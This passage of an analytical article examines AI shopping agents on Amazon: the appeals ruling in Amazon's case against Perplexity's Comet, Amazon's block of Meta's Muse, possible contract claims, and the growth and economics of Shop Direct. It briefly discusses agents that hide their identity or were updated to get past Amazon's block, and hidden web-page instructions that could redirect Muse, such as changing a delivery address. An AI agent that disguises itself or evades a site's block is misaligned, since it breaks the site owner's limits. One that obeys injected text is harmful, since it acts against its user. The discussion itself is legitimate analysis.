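The appeals court decided that Amazon couldn't have this injunction because it would probably lose on these two claims. The ruling doesn't give Comet a right to access Amazon's store or require Amazon to serve an agent it detects, so the many headlines saying that Perplexity could shop on Amazon were true only in a limited sense. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

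Smith also wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity might be responsible for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers wrongs such as trespass and negligence. He didn't decide whether Amazon had authorised the access or whether the cost of developing measures to block Comet counts as a loss under the CFAA. He also allowed that different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's computers.

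The result also depends on how Perplexity built Comet, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) pointed out, and a company with a different design might lose. Some agents run in a browser on their maker's computers, which open the shop's website when the customer makes a request, perhaps after logging in as the customer. Because those computers connect to the shop, the maker could not use Perplexity's strongest argument, that its own computers did not connect to Amazon's.

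Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, may run on Amazon's servers. It uses a browser to fill in merchants' checkout forms, and Amazon has not described any part of that browser as running on the customer's phone. If it does run on Amazon's servers, Amazon would find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that only the customer had accessed the merchant's website. Amazon would have other defences, the best being that most of the pages the agent uses are open to everyone. Still, the ruling against Amazon in this appeal might help it if a merchant ever sues over Buy for Me.

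### When does the maker of an agent become responsible?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Smith quoted EFF's description of Comet as the clearest he had. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it had reason to oppose a rule that holds browser makers responsible for what people do with their browsers. EFF later praised the ruling as a commonsense reading of how the technology works.

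The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could discourage journalists and researchers who study websites with automated tools. A newspaper investigating whether a shop charges some customers more than others may need software to collect the prices, and the shop has good reason to refuse. If ignoring that refusal could be a federal crime, the newspaper might drop the story. This is a strong reason to read the CFAA narrowly. It applies less directly to Comet, which acted for shoppers, but courts must give "access" the same meaning for everyone.

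The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, sided with Amazon. It argued that Perplexity itself enters the protected parts of the site, and that a bot that misidentifies itself to get past a restriction has no authorisation (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The appeals court never reached the second argument, which leaves a troubling question open. Under the August ruling, an agent that identifies itself and one that disguises itself are treated the same, as long as the user is the one who accesses the site. Since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, the CFAA now gives its maker little reason to be honest.

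Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, wrote that the opinion implies the maker of an agent will become responsible if it does enough to help the user. He called the point at which this happens "undefined and currently invisible", and expected inconsistent decisions and high legal bills while the courts worked out where that point was.

Goldman offered two older cases for comparison. In one, the television company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its machines, and a court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In the other, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against a company called RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up seats for concerts by Hannah Montana, a Disney television character. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, while RMG helped by passing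 their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

Comet has something in common with each. Its user presses the button, as Cablevision's customers did. But Perplexity's servers then choose every step, and if Kaba is right about the August 2025 update, Perplexity also helped its users get past a block. That update would be a natural place to draw Goldman's line, because Perplexity itself released it to all its users at once, without any shopper asking for it. The opinion mentions the dispute about the update only in a footnote.

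A court could also ask who the agent was acting for. A visit would be the customer's if Comet opened the page because the customer wanted a rucksack, but Perplexity's if Comet opened a thousand extra pages to build a price database for Perplexity, even from the customer's computer. This test would be easier to apply than one based on control, and it matches what people mean when they say that someone is acting for them. It would work against Amazon, because nearly everything Amazon has described Comet doing was for a customer.

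Goldman also wondered where the ruling leaves users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, perhaps Amazon could sue them instead. The CFAA seems a poor basis for that, since they have accounts and Amazon lets them in. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that breaking a website's terms is a matter of contract and that *Van Buren* keeps such disputes out of the CFAA. A customer who breaks a contract with Amazon could still lose the account and any attached Prime membership. Amazon has good commercial reasons not to punish people trying to buy from it, but the threat might deter them from using an agent.

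### Amazon asks for a rehearing

Amazon said it disagreed with the ruling and remained confident in its case, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. On 18 August it asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal *en banc*, normally before eleven judges instead of three. The court grants few such requests.

Amazon argued that the panel had used the wrong standard of review and that the panel's decision would "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). Appeals courts are supposed to defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are plainly wrong, and Amazon said the panel hadn't done so, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon also warned that the decision weakened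 website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents".

The complaint about the facts had some merit. The panel was free to decide what "access" means, because that is a question of law and the two companies largely agreed about which computer sent what to which. But how far Perplexity controls the Assistant is closer to a question of fact. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon on this point. It told the court that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control and had created "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon's position was weakened, however, because Chesney had written so little about control in the order that the panel had few findings to defer to.

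On Thursday 10 September, the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request to rehear the appeal, leaving the August opinion in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The denial doesn't mean the court's other judges agreed with Smith's reasoning, and it didn't end the lawsuit, which the August opinion had sent back to Judge Chesney's court.

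## September 2026: Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and relies on its terms of use

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced its Muse agent on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The announcement came two days before the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Perplexity case. Muse could shop on Amazon, and Meta offered it first in the United States, free for most uses.

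### How Muse shops

People use Muse by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person's agent runs on a cloud virtual machine, a self-contained computer that software creates inside a larger one. This machine has its own browser and holds the user's data, so Muse can keep working on a task after the user closes the app.

Someone who wants a waterproof rucksack under 30 litres can ask Muse to find and buy one. Muse opens shops' websites in its browser, fills in the checkout forms and asks the user for approval before it pays. It can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which generates a single-use card number so that the shop never receives the real one. Muse can also log in to websites with passwords the user has shared. It connects to some services directly instead of through its browser. Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers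 who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, lists Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify among these.

A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same machine and has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Sentinel treats reading differently from making changes, allows low-risk tasks and asks the user before anything consequential. Muse can presumably browse products without asking, but it has to ask before ordering one.

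### The block

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to "denied requests", so Amazon may have asked more than once. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, twelve days after the launch. Bishop (2026) broke the news at 11:05 that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

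People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a notice that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", the contract that customers accept when they use Amazon's site. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the notice reminded customers they had agreed to these conditions. The notice didn't mention Meta, and a customer could reasonably have taken it as a warning.

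Kitson thought the block would hardly affect Amazon's total sales, because people mostly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. That is probably right, and it meant Amazon risked few sales by acting in September 2026. If Amazon had waited to block Muse until millions of customers were ordering through it, it would have lost some of those orders.

### What Amazon objected to

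Amazon made five complaints about Muse in statements to several news outlets. Meta did not respond to GeekWire, Bloomberg or Business Insider, so its position here comes from its launch announcement, which predates the block.

Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would enter its store. Outsiders can't check what the companies said privately. But Meta had little reason to think Amazon would welcome Muse, because Amazon had used its robots.txt file to ask Meta's bots to stay away since August 2025.

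Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Meta doesn't address this in its announcement. This complaint is the easiest of the five for an outsider to test, because anyone who runs a website can ask Muse to visit it and then check the server's records for the name it gave. The test would show only how Muse behaved on that website that day, but if Muse did identify itself, that would be some evidence against Amazon's claim.

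Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both statements can be true, although TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) treated them as partly contradictory. Meta's announcement confirms that credentials, including passwords the user types into the browser, go into secure storage on the user's virtual machine. Meta denies only that the AI model sees them.

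This design protects against one kind of prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page can't make Muse reveal the user's Amazon password, because Muse doesn't have it. The design offers less protection after Muse has logged in. A hidden instruction to change the delivery address wouldn't require the password, so the user would depend on Sentinel to detect it.

It is also unclear how well the arrangement protects users from Meta itself. Meta promised to release another version, Muse Confidential VM, later in 2026. It encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could access the September version, though it doesn't show that Meta did. SiliconANGLE headed its discussion of Muse's security "Secure by design, sort of". Outsiders can't check how well users are protected from Meta without access to its systems.

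Amazon's complaint that Muse scrapes account data depends on what "scrapes" means. Any agent that opens a page of past orders receives whatever is on it, so the more important questions are whether the agent keeps the information and who else can use it. Meta says it doesn't share the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. But it does allow itself to train AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out, and the announcement doesn't specify whether those interactions include the Amazon pages Muse has read. Muse shows users a record of everything it has done, but they can't see what Meta does with the data afterwards.

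Finally, Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their history. Before the block, any customer could have tested this by comparing Muse's suggestions with Amazon's. The complaint is hard to reconcile with the previous one, since an agent that reads a customer's past orders could take them into account. Meta also says that Muse remembers its users' preferences. Poor recommendations would have given customers a good reason to stop using Muse, but they are a weak reason for Amazon to block it.

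### Muse compared with Comet and Buy for Me

The five questions about shopping agents show how much Muse has in common with Comet, and how both differ from Amazon's own agent.

| Question | Buy for Me on a merchant's website | Comet on Amazon | Muse on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the site's owner consent? | Often Amazon never asked | No, Amazon refused | No, Amazon refused |
| Does the agent identify itself? | Apparently, by its label and relay addresses | Not as an AI agent | No, according to Amazon |
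| Whose account does it use? | Probably none with the merchant | The customer's | The customer's |
| What data does it hold? | Amazon keeps a record of the order | Perplexity receives screenshots | Meta's cloud holds the login and data from the user's tasks |
| How can the owner refuse it? | Email Amazon or block the agent | Block it; Perplexity went to court to continue | Block it; Meta declined a request to leave |

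Link is less useful on Amazon than elsewhere. Its one-time card number protects people who buy from small, unfamiliar shops, but a customer who let Muse pay with the card stored in their Amazon account would not benefit from it, and probably wouldn't get Link's free returns either.

### Restaurants, airlines and supermarkets

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson defended the block in a statement that repeated, almost word for word, what the company had said about Comet in 2025. She again compared the agent with food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which Amazon says respect a business's decision not to take part.

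The history of these industries supports Amazon's principle better than it supports Amazon's description of how they operate. Delivery apps listed restaurants without permission until lawmakers in many places stopped them. Travel agencies haven't always respected refusals either. The Czech online agency Kiwi.com sold Southwest Airlines tickets without the airline's permission, and Southwest sued. In 2021 a federal court in Texas ordered Kiwi to stop while the case continued. Businesses that object to an intermediary have often won, but some needed a court or a new law.

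Neither comparison fits Muse very well. A delivery app publishes a restaurant's menu to thousands of people, and a travel agency sells an airline's seats through its own shop. Muse shops for one person, who already has an Amazon account. Amazon's statement about Comet also included a closer comparison, to delivery apps and the stores they shop from. A supermarket that turned away couriers would annoy some customers, but most people would probably accept that it had the right to. Amazon has more reason for caution than the supermarket, because a courier doesn't normally have the customer's password and years of purchase history.

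Amazon only partly meets the standard it sets for Meta. It is better at accepting a refusal, since it generally removes merchants from Shop Direct when they email, while Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. But Amazon complains that nobody told it an agent was coming, and Hitchcock Paper and Mochi Kids could make the same complaint about Amazon. Amazon has told a federal judge that its own shopping bot differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*. The bots do differ in their access to accounts and apparently in how accurately they identify themselves, but neither difference excuses Amazon from telling a shop owner before it sends the first order.

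### From hacking law to contract

The August ruling in the Perplexity case badly weakened Amazon's main legal tool, the CFAA. A week before Amazon blocked Muse, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now faced agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

Muse contacts Amazon from Meta's cloud instead of the customer's own computer, so Meta lacks Perplexity's best argument. Its position is closer to that of Power Ventures, which lost to Facebook in 2016. Meta could reply that each virtual machine belongs to its user, because Meta sets it aside for one person and runs it on that person's instructions. Cablevision won with a similar argument about television programmes that customers recorded on its machines. The argument would be stronger for the confidential version, since it would be hard to argue that Meta controls a machine it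 can't open. No court has decided the question for an agent built like Muse.

Even so, Amazon's notice relied on the Conditions of Use. Under the CFAA, the outcome depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the appeals court said it was the customer. That helps Amazon in contract law, because the customer is the one who accepted the terms. The court had also confirmed that Amazon could use its terms to regulate access.

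Amazon's terms of use are difficult to enforce against Meta because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon has several possible claims, but none is easy.

| Defendant | Claim | What Amazon would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Breach of the Conditions of Use | The customer let in an agent that the terms forbid | The loss is tiny |
| Meta | Breach of the same terms | Meta accepted them too | Meta can say that only its users visit Amazon |
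| Meta | Inducing customers to break the terms | Meta knew of the contract and deliberately caused breaches that cost Amazon money | Proving intent and loss |
| Meta | Unauthorised access under the CFAA | Meta accessed Amazon's computers itself | The August ruling, though Comet has a different design |

Amazon's claim against customers for breach of contract is the simplest and the least useful. Damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer buys a $60 rucksack through Muse and would otherwise have looked at advertisements worth $1.50 to Amazon. Amazon has lost $1.50. If the customer would otherwise have bought the rucksack from another shop, Amazon has lost nothing and gained a sale. Any realistic figures would also show little or no loss per purchase. After a million purchases like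 the first, Amazon might be owed $1.5 million, but it would have to claim the money from up to a million of its own customers.

To win the same claim against Meta, Amazon would have to show that Meta had accepted the Conditions of Use. A company can accept terms without signing anything. In the Southwest case, the court thought that Kiwi had probably bound itself by continuing to use the airline's website after it knew the terms. Meta knew that Amazon objected, because Amazon had asked it to leave. But Kiwi was selling tickets for its own business, whereas Meta would say that its users visit Amazon and that it only supplies the software. The dispute would again be about who is using the website, and Amazon lost more or less the same argument in August.

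A claim for inducing breach avoids that problem because it applies to people outside the contract. If Meta knew that its users had promised to keep agents out of their accounts and still offered them an agent that entered them, Amazon could argue that Meta caused them to break the promise. Amazon could also cover all the purchases in a single lawsuit. Meta's best reply would be that it built Muse to run errands across the whole internet and wasn't trying to make anyone break a contract with Amazon. That reply became harder to make once Meta refused Amazon's request.

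In such a case, Amazon would mainly want an injunction ordering Meta to keep Muse out of its store, rather than money. Southwest obtained an injunction on a contract claim, so the remedy is possible, but Amazon would again have to prove harm that money can't easily repair. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of such harm weak. Amazon could collect better evidence, such as examples of customers blaming it for Muse's mistakes.

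Amazon doesn't appear to have sued Meta. It has little need to as long as its technical block works, and it signed a cloud agreement with Meta in October. Amazon could still close the accounts of customers who keep trying to use Muse, but that is an unattractive option.

### The amended complaint against Perplexity

On Monday 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin said Amazon was relying on contract law instead of hacking law in both moves. Amazon had based its original complaint only on the CFAA and its California equivalent.

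Amazon probably has a stronger contract claim against Perplexity than against Meta, because it has more history with Perplexity. In its letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to stop using its agents in the store unless the two companies reached terms. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to rely on Perplexity's own promise, regardless of what customers had accepted. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or relied on it to its detriment, so Amazon would also need to show one of these. It might argue, for example, that it held off from suing.

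Perplexity had also managed several Amazon accounts of its own for its earlier service, Buy with Pro, and whoever opened them presumably accepted the Conditions of Use. Perplexity could answer that it had stopped using those accounts and that Comet works in other people's accounts. A court would then have to decide whether the terms restricted Perplexity everywhere on Amazon's site or only in the accounts it had opened.

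Amazon's amended complaint also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. The statement was most likely about the route Comet's data takes, since Perplexity had argued that its servers exchanged information only with the customer's computer and never accessed Amazon's computers.

If that is what Amazon means, the accusation could be important, because Judge Smith limited his ruling to the evidence before him and allowed that different facts might lead to a different result. Records showing that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly during customers' purchases would undermine the main factual basis of Perplexity's victory and could revive the hacking claims. Evidence that the servers chose more of the Assistant's steps than Perplexity had admitted would help Amazon less, because Smith already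 knew that they sent instructions. The accusation is also unproven, and Amazon had a strong incentive to describe any discrepancy as a deception, since the appeals court had refused it a rehearing only eleven days earlier.

The case was still before the federal district court in San Francisco in early December 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint. The appeals court's decision had left Perplexity free of the March injunction.

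### Google, OpenAI and the competition authorities

TechSpot reported in September that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Its article quotes no statement from Amazon about such a plan, and it doesn't establish that Amazon had already put up an equivalent block against either company's shopping agent. The plan is also less new than the headline suggests, because Amazon had been using its robots.txt file to ask both companies' bots to stay away since 2025. Kitson also reported that Amazon doesn't allow any outside agent to make purchases in its store. A Google or OpenAI agent that tried to buy something there would therefore probably be blocked as Muse was, unless its maker reached an agreement with Amazon.

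No competition authority appears to have acted against Amazon for blocking agents. Retail Insight Network mentioned an antitrust suit against Amazon by New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, alongside the Perplexity ruling, but that suit concerns the company's delivery partners.

If a competition authority did take up the matter, it would have some basis for a case. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant and keeps rival assistants out of a store that a great many people use, and Perplexity has accused it of blocking rivals to stifle competition. But American law generally leaves even very large companies free to choose whom they deal with, and Muse's users can still shop at the many merchants that use Shopify. The authority would probably have to show that an assistant can't compete without access to Amazon, which would be hard while so few people buy anything through an agent.

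## October 2026: Shop Direct grows to about 250 million products

On 28 October 2026, about five weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, PYMNTS relayed a report by The Information that Amazon was listing about 250 million products from other sites. The Information's headline called these sites rivals, which overstates how much many of them compete with Amazon. PYMNTS described the products as coming from brands that don't sell on Amazon, and the merchants who complained in January were mostly very small shops.

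The news included a product count and a motive, and the count has better support. Schock reported that in early November Amazon announced a portal for merchants and said that tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops since the programme began. Thompson (2026), in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, reported the claim as hundreds of millions of products already being visible. Both versions are consistent with a catalogue of 250 million, though Schock's could include products that Amazon had since removed.

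The Information reported that the motive is to keep shoppers away from outside agents. Amazon's own explanation, given in March, was that it wanted to help customers find and buy a product "even if that product is only available in another store".

### How fast the catalogue grew

| Date | Products listed in Shop Direct | Products Buy for Me can order | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No figure | About 65,000 | Amazon |
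| November 2025 | No figure | More than 500,000 | Amazon |
| March 2026 | Over 100 million | Tens of millions | Amazon |
| October 2026 | About 250 million | No figure | The Information, through PYMNTS |
| November 2026 | Hundreds of millions | No figure | Amazon, through Schock and Thompson |

Between 11 March and 28 October, Amazon added up to 150 million products, or up to about 650,000 a day. That daily average is more than the total number of products Buy for Me could order the previous November. Staff could not check listings at that pace, so software or the merchants would have to catch mistakes like the trousers on Angie Chua's sticker.

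Shop Direct's figure may not match what a shopper would call 250 million different products, because it is unclear what counts as one product. A sweater in five colours and six sizes could count as one product or thirty, and a candle sold by forty shops could count once or forty times. Large retailers have the same problem when they count their own stock.

Subject to that caution, Shop Direct is no longer small beside Amazon's store. It lists about 250 million products, compared with the 300 million that Amazon offered with fast, free Prime delivery in April 2025. Shop Direct accounts for far fewer sales, because Amazon's store already carries most popular goods and Shop Direct lists the rest.

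Amazon has published far less about what customers do with the listings. Even if the "millions" of referrals it reported in March were ten million, at least nine in ten of the 100 million products had never brought a merchant a visitor, though Amazon had probably added many of them only recently. The November claim that customers "discovered" hundreds of millions of products presumably means that the products were available to find, since customers are very unlikely to have tapped on them all. Amazon has never published the number of orders, though an announcement that emphasizes totals would be a natural place for it.

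### Feeds or crawling

Amazon has not broken down where the extra 150 million products came from. The portal through which merchants can connect their own catalogues could not have contributed much, because Amazon opened it only after The Information had reported the 250 million figure. Nova Data, which sells software to Amazon sellers, had expected the portal by the end of June. The remaining sources are the feed firms, which had been sending catalogues since March, and crawling, which Nova Data describes as Amazon's method before March.

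In March the average was about 250 products per merchant. To add 150 million products at that rate, Amazon would have needed another 600,000 merchants, more than it had collected in the programme's first year. But feed firms tend to work for shops with large catalogues, and 1,500 retailers with 100,000 products each would also have been enough. The growth could mean that Amazon's crawlers added several hundred thousand small shops, most of them without their knowledge, or that a modest number of large retailers asked to join.

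Large catalogues supplied through feeds seem slightly more likely to explain most of the growth, because they add many products quickly and feeds were new. But retailers had told The Information that they thought bots were gathering their listings, and Amazon never said it would stop crawling. An up-to-date count of merchants would largely settle the question. If the count was still near 400,000, large catalogues must have supplied most of the increase.

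### The merchant workspace

Amazon calls its new portal the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. According to Schock, a merchant opens an account, confirms that they own the website and then shares a catalogue, either through a feed firm or by connecting directly to Amazon's Selling Partner API, which programs use to exchange data with Amazon. VersaFeed has joined the three feed firms that Amazon named in March. The merchant keeps control of stock, prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and can leave at any time. The workspace supports sales only to customers in the United States.

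The workspace also shows merchants which of their products are active and visible to customers. In January, EcommerceBytes asked Amazon how a brand could tell whether it was in the programme and got no answer. Merchants who register can now check in the workspace, but others still have to search Amazon for their own goods or watch for strange email addresses.

Amazon names no fee for taking part, but a shop needs either a feed firm, which may charge for its work, or a programmer who can connect it to the API directly. Larger shops already have one or the other. Karla Hackman, the jewellery artist who works alone and had only a few pieces on Amazon, could remove a listing with one email and a weekend's wait, but to correct one she would have to pay for help or learn to use the API.

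### What the data licence allows

Merchants who join must also accept Shop Direct's terms. According to Thompson, these give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, reproduce and create derivative works from what the terms call Merchant Catalog Data. Thompson summarises the terms instead of quoting them, so the exact limits of the licence are uncertain.

Amazon needs some permission of this kind because it can't lawfully show photographs that a shop owns or has the right to use without a licence or some legal exception. "Royalty-free" means Amazon pays nothing for the photographs, which most merchants who want free exposure would expect.

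The licence also lets Amazon create derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones, such as translations or adaptations. Amazon could rewrite a merchant's description, which several merchants complained of in January, or have its assistant turn it into part of a buying guide. Whether training an AI model on the descriptions creates a derivative work is disputed, but the separate right to "use" the data might cover training. The programme serves only American customers, but the licence is worldwide, so Amazon would not need to ask merchants again before showing their goods in Germany.

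The licence matters more for photographs and original descriptions than for prices. American copyright law doesn't protect bare facts, so Amazon needed no copyright licence to record that a notebook costs $40. But the law can protect photographs and original descriptions, so a merchant whose pictures Amazon took from the web without asking may have had a copyright claim. Registering gives Amazon permission, at least from then on, so merchants who join to correct Amazon's mistakes may be giving up part of their legal case against it. I expect few of them to read the terms with that in mind.

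Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids would have a further difficulty because she sells other brands' clothes and may be using their photographs, which she can license only if she has the right to. One of her suppliers also forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon. When Amazon copied her catalogue, she could truthfully say she hadn't listed the goods there. If she sent a feed, she would have to leave that brand out or argue that a Shop Direct listing doesn't count as selling on Amazon.

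How much merchants are giving away depends on whether the licence ends when they leave and whether Amazon can pass the data on, for instance to a company that builds shopping assistants with Amazon's kit. Being able to leave "at any time" is worth less if Amazon keeps the photographs and everything it has made from them.

In return, a merchant gets more accurate listings and a chance to reach customers who would otherwise never have heard of the shop, and pays no commission. That is probably a good deal for a young brand that already buys advertising to find customers, but it is a poor one for a shop whose customers chose it because it wasn't on Amazon. ILSR, the campaign group for independent businesses, warns that a listing can confuse such customers and damage their trust in the shop. Merchants who register have at least chosen to take that risk, unlike most of those listed before March.

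### A $50 order

Amazon takes no commission on Shop Direct sales, so it isn't obvious what it gains from them. When a marketplace seller sells a $50 rucksack, Amazon takes a commission, which it calls a referral fee. Its long-standing rate in most categories is 15%, or $7.50 on the rucksack. Nova Data notes that Shop Direct merchants don't pay the standard fee.

For every $50 customers spend on Amazon, the company earns perhaps $4 from advertising that depends on people looking at the store. From April to June 2026, Amazon sold $70.4 billion of goods itself through its website. Marketplace sellers account for about 61% of units sold. If their share of the money is similar, customers bought about $180 billion of goods in all. Amazon's $19.8 billion of advertising income was 11% of that, or $5.50 for every $50. The $4 guess is lower because some of the advertising runs on Prime Video and other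 companies' websites.

| How the customer buys the rucksack | Fee | Store advertising | Amazon's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a marketplace seller, after browsing Amazon | $7.50 | About $4 | About $11.50 |
| From a marketplace seller, through an outside agent | $7.50 | None | $7.50 |
| From a merchant, through Shop Direct | None | Up to $4 | Up to $4 |
| From a merchant, through Shop Direct and Buy with Prime | $1.50 | Up to $4 | Up to $5.50 |
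| From a merchant, through an outside agent | None | None | Nothing |

The figures in the table are revenue, not profit. They exclude the fees sellers pay Amazon to store and deliver goods, because Amazon has to do that work in return. Shop Direct's advertising figure is an upper limit, because someone who searches for "Faherty sweater" has already chosen a brand and is less likely than most shoppers to tap an ad for another.

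An ordinary marketplace sale is therefore worth about twice as much to Amazon as even the best Shop Direct sale. An outside agent's purchase in Amazon's store also brings in more than a Shop Direct sale, even if the agent ignores every advertisement. If Amazon cared only about income from the next order, it would do better to let Muse in than to list another 150 million products it earns no commission on.

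Shop Direct lists products that nobody sells in Amazon's store, so Amazon can't earn marketplace fees on them. It can either help customers find them elsewhere or hope they settle for something similar. Suppose 100 customers search Amazon for a rucksack it doesn't have. Without Shop Direct, 20 of them might buy a similar one for $50 from a marketplace seller, and Amazon would collect $150 in fees. If Shop Direct leads ten of those 20 to buy the rucksack they wanted from its maker instead, Amazon loses $75 in fees.

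To make up the $75 loss, Amazon needs some of the 100 customers to come back. Each later $50 marketplace order that would otherwise have gone to another shop is worth $11.50 to Amazon, so seven such orders would be enough. One extra order from each of seven customers doesn't seem unrealistic. These customer numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers, most of the gain comes from later visits and very little from the original order.

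Shop Direct also gives Amazon some useful data. Searches for products Amazon doesn't sell show unmet demand, and taps on Shop Direct listings show which brands would meet it. Amazon has promised not to use Buy for Me transaction data to decide what to stock, but searches aren't transactions, so it could still use them to choose which brands to invite into its marketplace, where it would collect the $7.50. This wouldn't obviously be bad for the brands.

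Amazon could also charge a commission later. At 5%, it would earn $2.50 on the rucksack. In March Amazon wouldn't discuss plans to make money from the programme. It would be awkward to charge merchants who never signed up, because they have no contract with Amazon that requires them to pay. The workspace would give Amazon such a contract, but that alone doesn't show that Amazon built it for that purpose.

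Marketplace sellers have the most reason to worry. Nova Data warns them of more competition from merchants who don't pay the standard fees. A marketplace seller keeps $42.50 of a $50 sale before other costs. A Shop Direct merchant could charge $45 for a similar rucksack, keep all of it except card fees, and appear in the same search results. The marketplace seller still has Prime delivery, which many customers value highly, but pays for it.

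### Agents or Google

The Information's explanation, that Amazon expanded the programme to counter outside agents, may account for Amazon's hurry in 2026, but it doesn't explain very well why Amazon started the programme. Amazon began linking to other shops in February 2025, before Perplexity released Comet and a year and a half before Meta launched Muse. Perplexity had already placed a few orders on Amazon through Buy with Pro, but that would be an odd reason for the largest American online shop to redesign its search results.

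Modern Retail (2026) described Amazon's broader aim as making its website the starting point for every online purchase, including purchases from other shops. The main obstacle is Google, which lets people search the goods of many shops without stocking any itself. Shop Direct does the same within Amazon, and its product feeds use a format close to Google's.

In Forrester's February survey, 71% of US online adults had recently searched for products on Google and 54% on Amazon. At least 25% had used both, and depending on the exact overlap, between 17% and 46% had searched on Google but not on Amazon. Even 17% is a large group, and Amazon could reasonably hope to win some of these shoppers by listing the products they were looking for.

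The survey doesn't show where people start their search. Someone who reads about rucksacks on Google and then buys one on Amazon counts as a user of both, and so does someone who tries Amazon first and turns to Google when Amazon has nothing suitable. Shop Direct is made for the second shopper and offers less to the first, who may have gone to Google to read reviews or because the browser's address bar leads there.

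The searches that Amazon suggested to customers in November 2025, such as "Jenni Kayne candle", also suit a search box better than an agent. Someone might type that after seeing the candle at a friend's house. An agent is more useful for requests like "a candle under $50 that doesn't smell of vanilla".

The two motives are hard to separate completely because Google also makes shopping agents, which Amazon has tried to keep out. A large catalogue helps Amazon compete with both Google search and agents. I still think competition with Google search was the main reason Amazon created Shop Direct, and that agents had more to do with how fast it grew in 2026. The October news came when many people were writing about agents, which may have made agents look like the only motive.

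### What a larger catalogue can't fix

Shoppers might leave Amazon for an outside agent because Amazon doesn't sell what they want. With about 250 million products in Shop Direct, that will happen less often, but other reasons for leaving don't depend on the size of the catalogue.

Adding more products to Shop Direct doesn't help customers find a lower price on something already sold in Amazon's store. Amazon said in its March announcement that Shop Direct shows products "not currently sold in Amazon's store". Suppose a marketplace seller offers a rucksack on Amazon for $60 and the maker sells the same one for $50 on its own website. Because the rucksack is already in Amazon's store, Amazon has no reason to list the maker's offer in Shop Direct, and the customer sees only the $60 price. An outside agent told to find the lowest price could find the $50 offer in a few seconds.

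This rule makes sense for Amazon, which would otherwise advertise lower prices than its own sellers offer. But it means that Shop Direct fills gaps in Amazon's range without turning Amazon into a comparison service, so Amazon still doesn't show shoppers every available offer.

Amazon also sells advertising, so a customer can't be sure whether the first rucksack in its results is the best one or is there because the seller paid. Outside agents may turn out to be no more neutral. Meta is an advertising company, and a commission from shops would give any agent's maker an interest in what it recommends. For now, though, an outside agent can at least compare Amazon with shops that Amazon doesn't want to send customers to.

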